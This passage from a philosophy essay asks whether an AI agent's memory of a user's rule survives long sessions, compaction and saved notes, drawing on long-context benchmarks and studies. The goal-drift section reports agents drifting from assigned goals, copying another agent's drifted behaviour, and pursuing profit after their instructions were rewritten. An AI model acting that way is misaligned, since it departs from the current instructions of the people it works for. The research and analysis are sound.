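| Qwen3-4B, no shared words | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 77.0% |
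| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 75.4% |

The decline therefore depends heavily on how the model has to use the information. The same paper proposes using the question to adjust how a model encodes the positions of words, which raised the larger model's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%. The hidden sentence was in the context all along, so some of the earlier failures were like Kate's blank in her history exam, when she couldn't recall a date that was still in her memory.

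The kind of text in between also matters. In *UNREAL* (2026), the model always had the passage it needed. Adding passages that a search system had retrieved for the question lowered scores more than adding the same number of random ones, and the gap grew as the number increased. So a long discussion of which other folders the agent may change could interfere with Marek's remark more than a whole day on the login page.

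A model can answer correctly without using the hidden sentence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to texts of up to a million characters, very roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. This comes closer to checking that the model acts because of the earlier remark, just as the recipe had to be nut-free because of Hanna's message.

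In *ATLAS*, the widest comparison for larger models, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on texts of eight lengths, from 8,000 tokens to a million, and averaged each model's scores over the lengths. Longer intervals between lengths counted for more, so the range from about 500,000 to a million tokens makes up roughly half of the average up to a million. The table shows the results for three basic abilities taken together: finding items, combining scattered information and reasoning in several steps.

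| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 |

Newer models have replaced these too and may do better, but the results still show that a model can lose one ability over a long text and keep another. GPT-5.2's average for learning from examples in the text was still 98 up to a million tokens, while its average for finding particular items among eight similar ones fell from 88 to 47. A state acquired from early text might likewise keep guiding a model in some ways after it has stopped guiding it in others. On Schwitzgebel's view, this could be an in-between case of belief.

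Some of the declines occurred because the test program cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, and Huang and colleagues warn that such drops reflect both real weakness and text that didn't fit. If the program had cut Marek's remark, the model would have had no basis for a belief about the archive.

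### Text that pulls the agent away from its goal

Most of a long session is the agent's own earlier actions, along with messages from people who may want something different.

Arike and colleagues studied how long sessions affect an agent's goals, using a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's main goal was to keep emissions low at the companies it invested in, but it was to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to its main goal. They ran each test 20 times with four models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its main goal almost perfectly after 64 rounds of trading, which took up more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

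To find out whether distance alone caused the drift, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. With one exception, drift scores were then much lower, and they rose very little as the message got longer. In another test, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it is less secure than the finding about distance. If it is right, a day of work on the login page threatens Marek's archive less than a day spent deleting other folders at his request.

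Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift in each round as:

> drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B)/T

Here A is the money in stocks that suit the agent's goal, B is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift score of 0.2. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero during 30 rounds of pressure from news stories and unhappy investors.

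The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-round run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and let them continue for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test with a goal switch, most of the models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The effect seems to depend on the setting, since it differed in a smaller experiment about ordering patients in an emergency department.

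After 15 rounds of pursuing profit, the researchers rewrote the agent's original instructions to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, kept pursuing profit even though the instruction to do so was no longer in the text. A conversation-bound goal may therefore outlast the instruction that produced it, provided that the rest of the text still reflects the goal. But these agents may only have been repeating their earlier actions. To show that they still had the goal of making a profit, we would need to see them pursue it in a new way, such as by negotiating lower fees.

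A model's beliefs can also change as text builds up in its context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after the models talked or read. In the conversations, another model debated them or tried to persuade them on 60 moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety questions. In the reading tests, the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and the researchers measured their views with 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control. The models could also do their own research online.

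| Model | Changed its answer after debate | After persuasion | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

These models are also out of date. Ten rounds of argument changed more answers than a book did, so the amount of text can't be the main cause of the changes, although the questions also differed. A model that gives up a view because of a good argument hasn't lost it through an interruption, and how hard a view is to change is a separate question from whether it is standing.

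Another result in the study raises more doubt about whether the models had settled views. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences in the reading that were most relevant to each question, and the changes did not consistently shrink. If a woman's opinion on gun control moved to the right after she read a long conservative book with every mention of guns blacked out, we would suspect her answer reflected the general tone of what she had just read. But this experiment covered only two models and ten questions.

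The researchers asked again immediately and did not measure how long the new answers lasted. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so in a new conversation without the added text, the model should return to the answers it learned in training. In that case, the new view is confined to the conversation that produced it.

### An idle pause

On Monday night the agent waits eleven hours for Marek to approve a payment, and during that time no computer runs the model on his task. The provider keeps the text unchanged and may also keep some intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again. If the provider deletes these results to save space, the model can recompute them from the text in the morning.

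A pause in a session doesn't change what the agent is likely to do next, as long as the provider uses the same model and settings. This follows from how language models work, so it hardly needs an experiment. The studies of drift measured session length in rounds and tokens rather than hours.

Human memory is less stable. Peterson and Peterson's students forgot most of their three-letter items within 18 seconds of counting, and a person's brain keeps changing during sleep. A belief that she still holds in the morning has therefore survived changes that might have destroyed it. Nothing happened to the agent's state during the eleven hours, so its survival doesn't show that it was especially secure.

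A pause can still cause mistakes, because the world changes while the text stays the same. Suppose the auditors finish their work overnight. A person waking up knows that hours have passed and may wonder whether last night's instructions still apply. An agent whose text contains no dates or times might treat Marek's remark as if he had just made it. In that case the agent's state has survived the night but is out of date.

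### Compaction

On Wednesday the agent's window is almost full. The details of compaction differ from one system to another, but it usually works like this:

1. The program that runs the agent notices that the text is close to the limit.
2. It gives the model the text so far and asks for a summary of the decisions made, the work still to do and anything else that the agent will need.
3. It starts a new window containing the developer's instructions, the summary and sometimes the most recent messages.
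4. The agent continues from this shorter text. The model no longer receives the older text, though a copy may remain on a disk.

A summary of 5,000 tokens might replace 900,000 tokens of text, so most of the detail has to go. What happens to the state about the archive depends on what the model includes in the summary. If the summary includes both the rule and the reason for it, the agent can do nearly everything it could before. If it includes only the rule, the agent will spare the archive on Thursday, but would have no reason to object if a colleague suggested correcting a few spelling mistakes in the auditors' copy as well. If it includes neither, the state has ended, as Beth's belief about her brother did when the accident destroyed her memory.

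When the rule does reach the new window, it comes from what the agent had retained, and Marek doesn't have to repeat it. So the agent's state meets the condition that Ella's belief about the plumber failed to meet when her husband had to repeat the news at breakfast. The new text paraphrases Marek's remark, but people also tend to remember the gist of what someone said, not the exact words.

Some experiments show that a model can do better with less text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that RULER, the standard long-context test, has become too easy for the leading models, so the paper also uses OOLONG-synth, a newer test in which a model has to combine facts scattered through a document. A fairly small model trained to manage its own context did worse than GPT-5.4 on short documents but about as well on documents of more than 40,000 tokens, even though GPT-5.4 had a million-token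 window and received each document whole. On the long-context test LOFT, *UNREAL* found that models did better when given only selected passages than when given the full text.

These results don't show that a goal or belief will survive compaction. A system that selects passages to answer a question can use the question to decide what to keep. But when the model writes its summary on Wednesday, nobody knows that the disk will fill up on Thursday. Beliefs are useful partly because they guide people in situations nobody foresaw, and information that matters only in such situations is easy to leave out of a summary. Perrier and Bennett warn that earlier decisions may be lost or even reversed if the history passed to a model is incomplete or changes the meaning of what came before.

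A better experiment would copy Marek's session just before compaction and have the model write 100 summaries of it. The researchers could then give the agent continuing from each summary a full disk and count how many agents spare the archive. Suppose 70 do. Then the state, as it was on Tuesday, had a 70% chance of surviving compaction, and it is hard to say whether it would have survived.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a standing state must be able to survive compaction. If survival has to be certain, hardly any state will qualify, and few human beliefs would pass a similar test about sleep. If survival only has to be more likely than not, a state with a 51% chance of surviving is standing and one with a 49% chance isn't, even if both would lead the agent to do the same things on Tuesday. The chance also depends on how the developer words the request for a summary. If the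 developer added "list everything the user has forbidden" on Tuesday afternoon, the chance might rise from 40% to 95%. The agent's state about the archive would then become standing, although nothing about the agent or its text had changed.

### A fresh start from saved notes

The session that begins on Thursday relies on notes and doesn't include even a summary of the earlier text. The agent used a tool to write the notes to a file while it worked, and the file remained when the earlier session ended. When a new session starts, the program either puts the file into the window or tells the agent where to find it.

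The agent keeps what it wrote in its notes and loses everything else, unless it can also search old transcripts. Notes differ from compaction because the agent writes them as it works, often before it can tell what will matter. It can correct them later, and people or other programs may be able to edit them. The agent may also fail to open the notes file.

Some systems choose which notes to use, as the Smallville agents did with their memory streams. In such a system, Marek's rule could stay in the file and still not reach the model on Thursday, because a full disk seems unrelated to auditors. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that the Smallville agents also drew general conclusions from their observations and added these to the stream. If Marek's agent did the same, it might record that he is careful about anything the auditors will see, and this could protect other files he never mentioned.

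The closest measurement is the experiment in which models continued from the full transcript of an agent that had drifted. It shows that a new model can adopt a pattern of behaviour from text that another model produced. Notes, unlike a transcript, would leave out most of the earlier actions. If agents drift by copying what they have done before, starting from notes might even protect them from drifting, but it would also remove any reminders of the right goal that the transcript contained.

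### Whether notes are records or beliefs

Someone may object that saved notes are only records. On this view, the agent's belief about the archive ended with the old session, and the agent forms a new one on Thursday by reading the file, much as a man who has forgotten an appointment learns of it again from his diary.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some written records are part of what a person believes. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the museum's address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and also goes. We would say Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should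 say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the information in it explains his actions in the same way that Inga's memory explains hers.

An opponent could say Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Either claim complicates the explanation without improving it.

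They don't count every written record as a belief. Otto's notebook has four features that an encyclopedia in a library lacks:

- **Constant use.** When the information in the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic trust.** When he reads an entry, he accepts it straight away.
- **Past acceptance.** The entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary.

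Whether an agent's notes have these features depends on how the developer built the agent. If the program puts a short file into the context window at the start of every session, the agent uses the notes constantly and has easy access to them. If the agent has to decide for itself to search thousands of files, neither may be true. The agent also doesn't trust its notes automatically if the developer has told it to check each one against other evidence first, though this may be a sensible precaution. Marek's rule probably meets a version of the last condition, since the agent wrote it down after he stated it, but nobody knows whether the agent accepted anything consciously. A note that someone else slipped into the file would not meet that condition.

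Many philosophers think that Clark and Chalmers extend the mind too far. Anyone who denies that the address in Otto's notebook is part of his mind will want to deny, for the same reason, that Marek's rule is part of the agent's mind. But Otto still has his own wants and plans while his notebook is shut, whereas between sessions the notes may be almost all that distinguishes the agent from any other use of the same model. This could mean that there is no believer for the notes to belong to, or that the notes are more central to the agent than the notebook is to Otto. Which of these is right depends on who or what has the belief or desire.

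Even if saved notes are just records, the objection applies only between sessions. On Monday afternoon the agent didn't need to open a file, because Marek's remark was already in its window. Calling the text in the window a record too repeats the rereading explanation, which applies as much to Hanna's one-hour conversation as to four days of work.

### What length adds under each requirement

If a standing state has no minimum duration, a longer context window or session doesn't make a state better qualified to be one. Suppose the agent was listing the tables in the old database a minute after Marek's remark. If it would have refused a request at that moment to tidy up the archive, and the remark had no effect on the list, the state already met the definition. Another three days could only add evidence, since a longer session gives researchers more moments at which to copy the text and test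 the agent, and more chances to see whether the state guides it in different situations.

A longer session can also weaken the case for a standing belief or desire. Huang and colleagues found that models generally become less able to use a particular item in their text as the text approaches a million tokens. So the longer Marek's session runs within one context window, the less confident we can be that his remark would still guide the agent.

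If a standing state must last for a minimum time, any minimum short enough to include brief human beliefs will also include the agent's state. Omar's belief about his cup lasted three minutes, and the agent may have had its state for that long before Marek finished his coffee. A minimum of a week would exclude the agent's state, but it would also exclude Omar's belief and the belief about the bridge that Tomas formed five minutes before he died. The minimum would have to be in units of time, not tokens, since a million tokens can take minutes or days to accumulate.

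Even if only the time a computer spent running the model counts, the agent might have had its state for six hours of the four days, which is still far longer than Omar had his. It is also unclear why the pauses shouldn't count, since we include the time a man spent asleep when we work out how long he has believed that his sister lives in Oslo.

If a standing state must survive interruptions, the size of the context window matters much less than what happens when the context is compacted or a new session starts. An idle pause is too easy a test, because the text in the window doesn't change. A larger window only postpones compaction. Suppose one agent has a 200,000-token window and always includes the user's prohibitions in its summaries, while another has a million-token window and often leaves them out. Over a week's work, the first agent is more likely to keep Marek's rule.

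If the agent loses the rule on Wednesday, it may still have had the state on Tuesday, just as Ella may have believed her husband at bedtime even though she couldn't remember at breakfast what he had said. But having a standing state on Tuesday doesn't guarantee that a user can rely on it later. Marek needs the agent to spare the archive on Thursday, so he should find out how it writes its summaries and notes before he asks how many tokens it can hold.
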